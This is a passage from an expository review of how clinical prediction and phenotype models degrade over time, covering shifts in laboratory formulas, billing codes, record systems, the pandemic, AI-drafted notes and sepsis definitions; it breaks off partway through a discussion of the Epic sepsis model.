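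Comparing adjacent years can miss slow decay. If a model lost 0.008 of AUROC a year relative to a new one, each yearly loss would be below the threshold of 0.01 that Ji and colleagues used, but the model would be 0.04 behind after five years. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison over longer gaps, with a "newborn" model from the same calendar year as the baseline. With a training method called TransGLM, performance at Mass General Brigham in Boston was 6.5% lower after two years and 18.0% lower after eight. On data from Duke, the declines were 5.7% and 24.8%.

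### How the test works

Ji and colleagues treated each outcome in each year as a separate task. They made three yearly comparisons for diagnoses and five for laboratory results and procedures, which gives 1,010 tasks. For each task they took these steps:

1. Split the patients into training, validation and test groups, keeping all of a patient's samples in one group.
2. Fit one logistic regression to last year's data and another to the current year's.
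3. On the validation patients, check that at least 25 people had the outcome in each year, that both models did better than chance, and that the 90% confidence interval for the new model's advantage lay above zero. Tasks that failed a check went no further and counted as unaffected.
4. On the test patients, measure the difference in AUROC. Then swap the two models' rankings for a random selection of patients and measure it again, 2,000 times.
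5. Calculate the P value as (1 + m) / 2001, where m is the number of random swaps that gave a larger difference than the real one.

If the two models were equally good, randomly swapping their rankings should produce differences similar to the real one. A patient could have 12 monthly samples in a year, and these tend to resemble each other, so the test swapped all of a patient's samples together. Swapping them separately would have treated 12 similar months as independent evidence.

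With so many tests, some small P values will occur by chance. Ji and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep false alarms to 5% of the accepted results on average. It sorts the P values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th P value is at most 0.05 × k / (number of tests).

They also required an AUROC difference of more than 0.01, since a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large sample. A difference of 0.01 means that, out of every 100 pairs of a case and a non-case, the old model ranks about one more pair in the wrong order. Whether that matters to patients depends on how a hospital uses the model. The scan could not detect changes that affected only calibration.

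### Which outcomes changed

Ji and colleagues found harmful change in 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%). Of these, 62 were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The table breaks down the results by type of outcome, with totals calculated from the number of outcomes and yearly comparisons.

| Type of outcome | Affected before 2020 | Affected in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses | 2 of 200 (1%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |
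| Procedures | 2 of 168 (1%) | 10 of 42 (24%) |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 32 of 400 (8%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |
| All | 36 of 768 (5%) | 62 of 242 (26%) |

The two affected diagnosis tasks before 2020 were both for upper respiratory tract infection, in 2018 and 2019. In an ordinary year, a one-year-old model for a new diagnosis was seldom much worse than a newly trained one. But the diagnosis models began with 2017 data, because Ji and colleagues needed three earlier years of claims to confirm that a diagnosis was new. Their results therefore do not show how the switch to ICD-10 in 2015 affected these predictions.

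Laboratory results made up 32 of the 36 earlier tasks, but these were not 32 separate changes in medicine. Ten came from a single test of kidney function. Others may reflect problems in the data, since laboratories used different units and reference ranges, and some missing values appeared as zeros. Ji and colleagues corrected most of these problems but note that they missed one test, the variation in red blood cell size, which was among the affected outcomes in 2017 and 2018. The insurer also received results only from laboratories it had contracts with, so a new contract could have made an abnormal result look more common.

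### What the 93% figure shows

A serious loss of accuracy in a small group may have little effect on the average, so Ji and colleagues also searched for affected subgroups. They marked each current sample for which the old model's prediction was further from the truth than the new model's. They then trained a decision tree to predict these marks from the patient's inputs and outcome, and repeated the test on held-out patients whom the tree had selected. They found an affected subgroup in 93.0% of tasks.

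Letting the tree use the outcome helps to explain past errors, because a change in practice can affect only the patients who have the outcome. If doctors begin to screen for a cancer at 45 instead of 50, for example, an old model will miss cases among people aged 45 to 50, and the affected patients are the people of that age who turn out to have cancer. But a doctor cannot use such a tree to decide whose prediction to distrust today, because nobody yet knows who will have the outcome.

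More seriously, choosing patients by outcome can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose month of birth has no effect on a disease. The old model gives people born in odd-numbered months a risk of 10% and those born in even-numbered months 11%, while the new model does the opposite. The new model is closer to the truth for people born in odd months who get the disease and those born in even months who do not.

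If these two groups form the subgroup, all its cases were born in odd months and all its non-cases in even months. The new model ranks every case above every non-case, so its AUROC is 1 and the old model's is 0. Held-out patients would give the same result, because it follows from how the subgroup was chosen. The other checks would not prevent this either. One limited a subgroup to 75% of samples, and this one has about half. Another rejected a subgroup if the new model was clearly better outside it, but here the new model is worse outside it. Real models have many useful inputs, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour the new model.

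The results also depended heavily on the method used to define subgroups. In a trial on five common diagnoses over three years, decision trees produced 14 affected subgroups, while logistic regression and random forests produced none. Ji and colleagues chose decision trees because that method produced the most, so a different one might have given a figure far below 93.0%.

Ji and colleagues checked whether the differences between models were more than noise for one outcome, training in self-care. The errors of the 2015 and 2016 models differed more than those of two models trained on different parts of the 2016 data, which suggests a real change for that outcome. A stronger check would run the whole subgroup search on pairs of models from the same year, to measure how often it finds a subgroup when nothing has changed. Without that check, the 93.0% is not good evidence that nearly every outdated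 model harms some recognisable group of patients.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, define subgroups by inputs alone, so a hospital can tell who belongs to one before the outcome occurs. Experts must set the minimum size of a subgroup and the smallest increase in error worth finding before the test begins. The method then splits the change in a model's average error within a subgroup into two parts:

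change in error = effect of a different mix of records + effect of different outcomes for the same records.

It tests each part separately and then looks for the few variables that could explain it. Because it compares the same model in two settings, a subgroup could count as affected just because its outcomes had become harder to predict. Combining input-based subgroups with a newly trained model would avoid that problem.

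### A new formula for kidney function

The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, which laboratories calculate from the level of creatinine, a waste product. A value below 60 for more than three months indicates chronic kidney disease, but Ji and colleagues counted any value below 60 as abnormal.

Laboratories calculated eGFR with one of two formulas, the older MDRD or the newer CKD-EPI, and recorded the results under different codes. Some codes were also specific to Black or non-Black patients, so the scan had six outcomes for what was essentially one test. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the data switched to CKD-EPI, and four of the six outcomes were affected in 2018.

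A 2017 model for low MDRD results could correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function and still be marked wrong, because the laboratory now filed the low value under CKD-EPI. The 2017 model for low CKD-EPI results was trained on patients of a few laboratories that had switched early, and it missed many low results elsewhere. Ji and colleagues call this label shift because the frequency of each outcome changed, but the cause was a change in how laboratories recorded results.

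They repaired it by merging the six outcomes, so that a low eGFR counted under any code. The merged outcome's frequency stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% over the years. On 2018 data, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91. Training the repaired 2017 model required no data from 2018, only the knowledge that the codes referred to the same test.

However, merging codes does not make the two formulas agree. In *The MDRD equation underestimates the prevalence of CKD among blacks*, 6% of the white patients with a CKD-EPI value between 60 and 89 had an MDRD value between 45 and 59. A classifier with a cut-off of 60 would classify these patients differently depending on the formula, even for the same blood sample. The high AUROC of the merged models suggests that this mattered little for ranking patients, but it could matter more for a phenotype classifier that relies on the cut-off.

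The same problem returned when kidney specialists recommended a 2021 version of CKD-EPI that leaves out race. Labcorp (2022), a large US laboratory company, said that one new result code would replace two old ones when it switched to the new formula on 28 February 2022. A classifier that recognised only the old codes would have received no further eGFR results from Labcorp. Adding the new code restores the results, but the new formula can give the same patient a different eGFR. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* found that the new formula raised the share of Black adults with an eGFR below 60 from 7.1% to 9.9%, and lowered it among other adults from 7.5% to 5.9%.

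A hospital can fix this more fully by recalculating old results with the new formula, because the creatinine test itself did not change. It would also need to recalculate some recent results. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* cites a 2023 survey in which 65.8% of laboratories had adopted the new creatinine formula, so two patients tested on the same day could have results from different formulas.

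### Fewer visits and more prescriptions in 2020

The changes in 2020 affected outcomes across many kinds of care, including coughs, fevers, colon polyps, cataracts, skin growths, cancer screening and vaccination. To look for a common cause, Ji and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a sample came from April to December of 2019 or the same months of 2020. They then tested the inputs that this model used and found that 781 had changed in frequency.

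Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell, as did eye care, physical therapy, mammograms, laboratory panels and chemotherapy, while telemedicine increased. Two-view chest X-rays became less common, probably because fewer people went to emergency departments. Single-view chest X-rays became more common as hospitals used portable machines for COVID-19 patients.

Claims with diagnosis codes for diabetes, high blood pressure and high blood lipids also fell, but prescriptions for the main drugs that treat them rose. Ji and colleagues infer that about as many people had these diseases as before, but fewer came in for routine visits. The evidence is weaker for blood lipids, because prescriptions for statins, the usual treatment, could have risen for other reasons. Some health systems began offering cheap heart scans in 2019, which led to more statin treatment, and another study found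 that doctors prescribed statins more often in telemedicine visits than in person.

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) introduces the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in what clinicians record and when, while patients' underlying health stays the same. Such a shift changes the mix of recorded inputs and what a given record indicates about a patient's health. After March 2020, for example, a month without visits was weaker evidence that a patient was well.

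A phenotype classifier that counts diagnosis codes would miss more patients in such a year. Suppose that people with diabetes average three visits a year with a diabetes code, that the visits occur independently, and that a classifier requires two codes within the year. The classifier would find 80% of these people. If the average fell to two visits, it would find 59%. With a two-year window that included one normal year, the share would fall only from 98% to 96%. A rule that also accepted prescriptions would lose even fewer patients.

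Ji and colleagues tried several such remedies on the models for headaches, whose frequency was about 0.51% in both years. The table shows the AUROC of each version of the model.

| Version | 2019 model in 2019 | 2019 model in 2020 | 2020 model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the past 30 days | 0.638 | 0.616 | 0.634 |
| Inputs from the past 365 days | 0.684 | 0.678 | 0.692 |
| Only drugs, demographics and month | 0.598 | 0.581 | 0.606 |
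| Estimates in place of missing inputs | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.668 |
| Old patients reweighted to resemble new ones | – | 0.611 | – |

None of the remedies closed the gap between the old and new models, so Ji and colleagues conclude that they failed. Using only drugs as inputs widened the gap, although prescriptions had continued through the pandemic. But lengthening the input window improved accuracy much more than retraining did. The 2019 model with a year of inputs had an AUROC of 0.678 in 2020, compared with 0.634 for a new model with 30 days of inputs. This improvement would not show up in a comparison that measures only the benefit of retraining. Headaches are only one outcome, and results for a short-lived symptom are a poor guide to chronic disease, where a long window should help more.

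The 2020 results also combine two normal months with the pandemic, and the new models used data that nobody had at the time. Ji and colleagues had claims only up to the middle of 2021, so they did not test whether models trained on 2020 were outdated a year later.

### A billing code that insurers stopped paying for

Specialists could traditionally bill for an inpatient consultation when a hospital doctor asked them to see a patient. Between 2018 and 2019, the share of samples followed by such a consultation within three months fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with congestive heart failure, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, and among those with narrowed heart arteries, from 3.5% to 1.2%. Both conditions became much weaker predictors of a consultation.

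The drop came from a change in payment rules, not in heart health. Ji and colleagues attribute it to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, which they report stopped paying for the codes in March 2018. But CMS's *Questions and Answers on Reporting Physician Consultation Services* (2012) dates the end of payment in traditional Medicare to 1 January 2010 and leaves Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, to set their own policies. Independence Blue Cross's *Reimbursement position for consultation codes (Medicare Advantage)* (2018) announced that this Philadelphia insurer would stop paying for the codes on 1 August 2018. Since Independence Blue Cross supplied data for the study, its own rule is the more likely cause.

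Doctors could still see the same patients, but they had to bill for an ordinary hospital visit instead. Among patients in Medicare plans, the rate of consultations fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019, while among other patients it stayed at 0.4%. Heart failure appeared in almost 2% of samples from Medicare patients and in fewer than 0.1% of the others. Insurance type was not an input to the models, so they had partly used heart failure as a substitute for it. The rule changed in the middle of 2018, so the 2018 model had already trained on some months under the new rule. Comparing the periods before and after the August change would probably have shown a larger break.

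On 2019 data, the 2018 model had an AUROC of 0.741 and the 2019 model 0.760. Ji and colleagues tried to correct the 2018 model by multiplying its predictions by 0.23 for patients with heart failure and by 0.33 for those with narrowed arteries, in line with the fall in consultations, but its AUROC dropped to 0.712. The correction probably failed because it left out most Medicare patients, who had neither condition on record but were subject to the same rule. Heart failure patients were still about five times as likely as average to have a consultation, yet the correction ranked many of them below people at lower risk. Removing the inputs whose meaning had changed, along with other unreliable ones, gave an even lower AUROC of 0.705.

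Merging codes would not work as well here as it did for kidney function. Independence Blue Cross provided no direct conversion from the old codes to the new ones. Doctors also use the ordinary hospital codes for visits that are not consultations, so adding those codes would recover the missing consultations but mix them with other care. For a classifier that used a specialist's consultation as evidence of disease, the specialist's note would be a better input.

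The date of the change also depended on the patient's insurer. In *Cigna to stop paying for consultation codes*, Moore (2019) reports that Cigna, another large insurer, would reject the codes in claims processed from 19 October 2019. Independence Blue Cross' *Reimbursement position for consultation codes (Commercial)* (2020) extended the rule to its commercial members from 15 April 2020. The codes could therefore have disappeared from a hospital's records in several steps, with no single date on which to look for a break.

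Ji and colleagues did not find harmful change in inpatient consultations in 2020, even though the rule for commercial members ended payment for many of the remaining codes that year. This may be because the codes became rarer for nearly everyone at once. The 2019 model could then have ranked patients about as well as a new one while predicting far too many consultations.

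## When a hospital replaces its record system

The new kidney formula and the consultation rule each affected one kind of entry. When a hospital replaces its record system, nearly every entry can change on the same day, even though the patients and their diseases are the same.

A model finds its inputs by the labels that the old system gave them. In the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess, for example, heart rate was item 211 until 2008 and item 220045 afterwards. A model looking for item 211 would have found no heart rates at all. Other changes keep the label but alter what it holds:

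- If temperatures switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a fever of 39 degrees looks like fatal cold.
- If "never smoked" comes preselected on the new admission form, the record fills up with non-smokers whom nobody asked.
- If a new note template lists symptoms to rule out, the words "joint pain" appear in the notes of patients who have none.
- If a timestamp used to show when a nurse drew the blood and now shows when the laboratory filed the result, every test seems to happen later.

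Replacing a record system often causes no error message, because a hospital model has to work with missing values. If the items from the old system are all empty, the program fills in the same standard value for every patient. In a logistic regression, the measurements then add the same amount to everyone's score. The model still gives each patient a probability, but it ranks patients by demographics alone.

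### The 2008 change at Beth Israel Deaconess

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) made the first thorough measurement of such a break in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. They used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the hospital's public research database, which covers 2001 to 2012. The public version hides the true dates, so researchers had usually tested their models on a random mix of all years. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay. The hospital replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision in 2008.

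Their models used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit, and 7.4% did. The inputs were sex, race and 181 laboratory results and vital signs. For each year from 2003 onward, the team trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

They supplied the measurements in two main ways. In the first, they kept each item code as a separate input. In the second, they sorted the 181 items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, converted the values to common units and averaged them. The two heart rate codes became one input, as did four codes for the white blood cell count. The table shows the average AUROC over all test years and the largest drop in AUROC from 2003 to any later year. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for sequential data.

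| Model | Average AUROC, item codes | Average AUROC, concepts | Largest drop, item codes | Largest drop, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The models that used item codes deteriorated rapidly in 2008. Grouping the items removed about 80% of the random forest's largest drop but only about 40% of the LSTM's. Logistic regression lost only 0.13 with item codes, but its average score was just 0.64, so it had little room to fall. The models also predicted whether a stay would last more than three days. For that outcome, grouping reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

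Yearly retraining did not quickly restore the models' performance. Just after the switch, the new codes appeared in only a small part of the training data, and the data did not identify items 211 and 220045 as the same measurement. Only GRU-D, which handles missing values explicitly, began to recover, after about two years of new data.

Automatic methods did not replace the manual work. Matching items by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. Compressing the item codes into 68 statistical summaries gave worse results than using the codes unchanged.

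Testing only on a random mix of years would have hidden much of the problem. The random forest with item codes had an AUROC of 0.82 in that test, compared with 0.76 in the year-by-year test. With grouped concepts, the AUROC was 0.86 on the random mix and 0.85 in the year-by-year test.

The experiment covers one hospital, one change of system and two outcomes. Nestor and colleagues also had the items of both systems when they built their groups. A hospital about to switch has both lists too, so it can group the items before the new system starts, but its clinicians would have to make their own groups. Grouping also cannot correct a change in habits. One item for mean arterial blood pressure suddenly became more common in 2004, four years before the new system arrived.

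Phenotype classifiers can fail in the same way if they use local item codes, as a diabetes rule might when it looks for blood sugar results. ICD codes are safer because they don't belong to any one record system. The 2010 rheumatoid arthritis classifier relied mainly on diagnosis codes and phrases in notes, which may be one reason it remained usable after its hospitals changed systems.

### Fields that appear and disappear

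Yearly testing raised similar concerns in other data. In *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) trained models at successive dates, as a hospital might have done, and tested each one on all later periods. Only two of their five medical datasets came from health providers: MIMIC-IV and the records of COVID-19 patients in southwestern Pennsylvania. The others were a US cancer registry, national COVID-19 case reports and liver transplant data.

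Models tested on a random mix of years mostly scored higher than any model that could have been in use at the time, which agrees with the result from MIMIC-III. However, Zhou and colleagues used MIMIC-IV data that began in 2009, after the switch to MetaVision, so they did not repeat the test of how a new record system affects models.

The closest equivalent to a new record system was a series of coding changes in the cancer registry. In 1983 the registry introduced a set of codes for the extent of a tumour, and the AUROC of models that predicted five-year survival from lung cancer jumped. A second set had replaced the first by 1988, and the registry removed the second set in 2003. Models that depended on the codes became much less accurate when the codes disappeared.

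Models trained on all years of registry data avoided the 2003 drop, but those trained on only the latest four years showed it once their training data no longer included years before 1988. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models with longer histories could rely on fields older than the 1988 codes. At Beth Israel Deaconess, a long history gave much less protection because the two systems had no item codes in common. Old data seem to help after a change only if some of the inputs are still recorded.

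### Emergency calls in Valencia

Free text has no item codes, but a new system can still change it. Emergency dispatchers in Spain's Valencia region write short notes on each incident. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,574,230 of these incidents from 2014 to 2025 in *dashi*, a paper about software for detecting dataset shift. Their models used only the notes to classify each incident as immediately life-threatening or not. This task resembles phenotype classification more than forecasting death does, because it concerns the patient's present state.

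A language model converted each note into a list of numbers. The distribution of these numbers shifted abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and how it stored information. Models trained only on the earliest calls generalised worst to the rest of the period.

The change in protocol and storage is a plausible cause, but the earliest models also had the least data, because each model trained on all the calls up to its own date. Training each model on the same number of calls would separate the two effects. New protocols may also have changed which incidents dispatchers labelled as life-threatening, in which case the reference standard changed along with the notes.

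Performance peaked in 2020 regardless of which years the models were trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to the COVID-19 lockdown, which reduced the variety of emergencies and made incidents easier to classify. They also found that the notes changed in March 2020, but they have not identified the source of the change. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement that year and could have missed the change in the notes.

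### Research data and live feeds

Even if a hospital keeps its record system, a model can be trained on one data system and used on another. Researchers usually train a model on a copy of the records in a data warehouse, but a model in use reads from the live system. Data in the two systems can differ in name, format and completeness.

In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) moved a model from Stanford's research warehouse to its live system. The model estimated whether a genetic test for blood cancers would find a harmful mutation. This task resembles phenotype classification because the mutation is either present or absent when the doctor orders the test. The team trained a random forest on warehouse data for 3,472 orders from May 2018 to September 2021. They then matched each input by hand to its source in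 the live system and ran the model on new orders from June 2022 to March 2023.

Despite this work, the inputs had somewhat different distributions in the live system. During the study, an update to the record software renamed some drugs, and the laboratory expanded the genetic test to cover more genes. The model's AUROC was 0.76 on past data and 0.77 in live use.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model was robust to these changes. But they had planned for only 100 live cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the live AUROC ran from 0.66 to 0.87, which is compatible with a loss of 0.10. The changes were also much milder than the one at Beth Israel Deaconess, since most inputs still had a usable match and the team was looking for problems.

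Live feeds can also deteriorate gradually. Kopanitsa followed four deployed systems. In the two acute care models, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. In the radiology model, worsening calibration was most strongly associated with a change in which inputs were available. When Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, measures of missing or late data explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration slope, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of the patient population. Pending results matter little to a phenotype classifier, but it is affected by forms that staff never complete.

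### When a test order is evidence

Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a laboratory order often predicts survival better than the result does. The effect was large for the white blood cell count.

| When staff ordered the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| At 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| At 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
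| At least a year after the previous test | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | High | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than those with an abnormal result at 4 pm. For 22 of the 272 tests, including cholesterol, patients who had the test were more likely to survive than those who didn't, probably because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

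The link between a test order and an illness depends on hospital routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, explains that hospitals collect many blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for ward rounds. If a hospital moved this routine collection to 4 am, a test at that hour would no longer suggest that a doctor was worried. The review also describes how researchers mistook a daily pattern in the blood sugar of critically ill patients for an effect of the body clock. At least part of the pattern arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

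New record systems often come with new order sets, which are lists of tests that a doctor can request with one click. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that doctors order a certain test for 60% of them and for 10% of everyone else. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of disease given an order = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.60 / 0.10) = 0.67,

which is a probability of 40%. The hospital then adds the test to its standard admission set, and 95% of patients with the disease and 90% of the others now receive it. The probability given an order falls to 10.5%, hardly more than the prevalence. A model that still assigns 40% to every patient with an order, and flags anyone above 30%, would go from flagging 15% of patients to flagging about 90%. A new screening rule would cause the same kind of concept shift.

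Using only test results would not remove the problem entirely, because a result exists only if someone ordered the test. Once the hospital tests everyone, the patients with results are healthier on average than before. Agniel and colleagues recommend updating models that use such process variables when hospital routines change.

Drug orders can work in the same way. In the Stanford model, a prescription for allopurinol was among the strongest predictors of a mutation. Doctors often give this drug to patients with leukaemia or lymphoma to prevent a complication of treatment, so the model's predictions partly reflected what the doctors already believed. Kim and colleagues warn that the model might not work where doctors associate allopurinol with other diseases.

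The amount of data in a record can indicate how ill the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade a patient's health before an operation. Patients in class 4, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and drug orders on almost seven times as many.

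A hospital that moves to a new record system may not transfer its whole archive. If it loads only the last two years, a patient with ten years of diabetes codes will have only two years of them in the new system. A classifier that counts codes or test days would give that patient a lower score, and one that requires a minimum amount of data might exclude the patient.

### Notes drafted by AI

AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, can change the wording of records throughout a hospital even when the record system stays the same. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in two Massachusetts health systems. They matched the groups by age, sex, race and earlier depression. The language model GPT-4o scored the symptoms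 described in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas. The table includes its scores for negative emotions, such as anxiety.

| Who wrote the note | Mean length in characters | Negative emotions score | Visits with a depression code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 13,629 | 2.05 | 9% |
| Human scribe | 16,252 | 1.79 | 12% |
| Doctor alone, same period | 7,932 | 1.57 | 12% |
| Doctor alone, previous year | 7,489 | 1.55 | 11% |

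All four groups had the same average score, 1.2, on a standard depression questionnaire. But the AI-drafted notes described more symptoms than the doctors' own notes, while fewer of the visits had a depression code. After AI scribes are introduced, a classifier that uses notes would therefore tend to find more depression, and one that uses codes would tend to find less.

Part of the difference in codes may come from the patients. In the AI group, 17% had received a depression code in the previous two years, compared with 20% of those whose doctors wrote their own notes in the same period. But after adjustment for earlier diagnoses and other characteristics, visits with an AI scribe were still less likely to lead to a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a psychiatric referral (odds ratio 0.83). Doctors who chose to use a scribe may also have differed from those who did not.

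The effect on note length varies between settings, so a hospital cannot assume its notes will change as they did elsewhere. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, the average progress note grew by only 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency notes became 690 characters shorter, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

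Other reports suggest that scribes increase the number of coded diagnoses, in contrast to the result for depression. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They also note that the diagnoses insurers use to adjust payments rose 14% at Riverside Health in Virginia, according to the company that sells the scribe. They point out that the additional diagnoses are often real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out.

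Billing data are harder to interpret. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield, a group of insurers, attributes $942 million in higher costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding. The insurers have a financial interest in that conclusion. UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, found that doctors who used AI scribes brought in more revenue, but could not tell whether the doctors had provided more care or coded it differently.

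More complete coding could have a large effect on a classifier that counts codes. Suppose that doctors record a patient's chronic disease at half of all visits, and that this share rises in the same proportion as diagnoses did at Texas Oncology, to about 68%. A rule that requires two codes within three visits would then find 76% of such patients instead of 50%. If the additional codes went to people without the disease, they would increase false positives. Longer notes could also help or hurt a classifier that counts mentions of a disease, because they may repeat a true diagnosis or list more conditions that the doctor considered and rejected.

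None of these studies tested a phenotype classifier on AI-drafted notes, and there still seems to be no direct evidence of how accurate classifiers are on them. Such a test would have to compare notes by doctor as well as by date, because the Massachusetts health systems introduced AI scribes gradually and unevenly. Two patients with the same disease, seen in the same week, could receive different scores because only one of their doctors used a scribe.

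## Sepsis alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic

New record systems and AI scribes change how staff describe patients. In the spring of 2020, the patients themselves changed within a few weeks, and the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts. The episode became a standard example of a clinical model failing because its data had changed, but it is hard to interpret, partly because doctors and researchers disagree about which patients have sepsis.

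### Several definitions of one condition

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single test detects it, and its definition has changed several times. Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis in silico*, explain that the original definition required an infection and signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as fever and a fast pulse. The 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, requires an infection and organ failure, which doctors measure with a points system called the SOFA score. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, note that Sepsis-3 has no objective standard for a "suspected infection" and that a revised SOFA score appeared in 2025.

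Rules for identifying sepsis in health records can't detect an infection directly, so they rely on what doctors do when they suspect one, such as ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three such rules to the same 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. They used each rule to evaluate the same set of predictions from version 2 of a widely used sepsis model made by Epic Systems. The rules included SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC uses to track the disease.

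| Definition | Main requirements | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture, antibiotics, higher SOFA score | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Suspected infection, inflammation, organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics, organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

If a hospital switched its sepsis definition from Sepsis-3 to the Adult Sepsis Event, PPV would fall by about half, even with the same model and patients. The choice of definition also affects comparisons between studies. The model had the highest AUROC under SEP-1, although it was trained on Sepsis-3.

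Billing codes identify yet another group of patients. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, chart reviewers found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, while explicit sepsis codes identified it in 1.0%. According to Al-Sultani and colleagues, such gaps can arise when coders miss a case because the doctor wrote only the name of the infection or an older term for inflammation, or when they leave out mild sepsis because another diagnosis matters more for the bill.

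### Trends by codes and by clinical data

Coding habits can also create a trend. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) counted sepsis in 7.8 million US hospital stays from 2009 to 2014, using both explicit codes and a clinical rule that combined blood cultures, antibiotics and organ dysfunction. Sepsis rose 10.3% a year by the codes, or about 63% over the five years, but 0.6% a year by the clinical rule, which is within the margin of error. Mortality among patients with sepsis fell 7.0% a year by the codes and 3.3% by the clinical rule.

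Doctors and coders had become more likely to record sepsis. Among patients who met the clinical rule, the share with an explicit code rose from 24.9% in 2009 to 30.5% in 2014. That increase is too small to account for the whole rise in codes, so more patients who did not meet the rule must also have received codes. The published counts suggest that the share of coded patients who met the rule fell from roughly 80% to below 70%, though different hospitals contributed data in the two years. A model trained on the 2014 codes would have learned a broader definition of sepsis than one trained on the 2009 codes.

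The clinical rule found more sepsis cases than explicit codes did, but it still made many errors. Against the charts of 510 patients, it had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a PPV of 70.4%, compared with 32.3% and 75.2% for the codes. Its results can also drift as testing habits change. Doctors were ordering more tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, so Rhee and colleagues left lactate out of their main trend. When they included it, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year, because more testing finds more abnormal results.

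In Hong Kong, codes and clinical data diverged in the opposite direction. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, examined 13.5 million public hospital episodes from 2009 to 2018. Sepsis rose 2.8% a year by a clinical rule but fell 4.0% a year by explicit codes. Using the American results to correct Hong Kong's coded trend would therefore have made it less accurate.

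### The Epic model from 2013 to 2019

Epic Systems sells the record software that many US hospitals use. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model, a form of logistic regression, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

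Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 stays at their hospital from 2018 and 2019. According to a summary by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.63. Alerts at a score of 6 or more caught 33% of sepsis cases (the sensitivity), and only 12% of those alerts were correct (the PPV).

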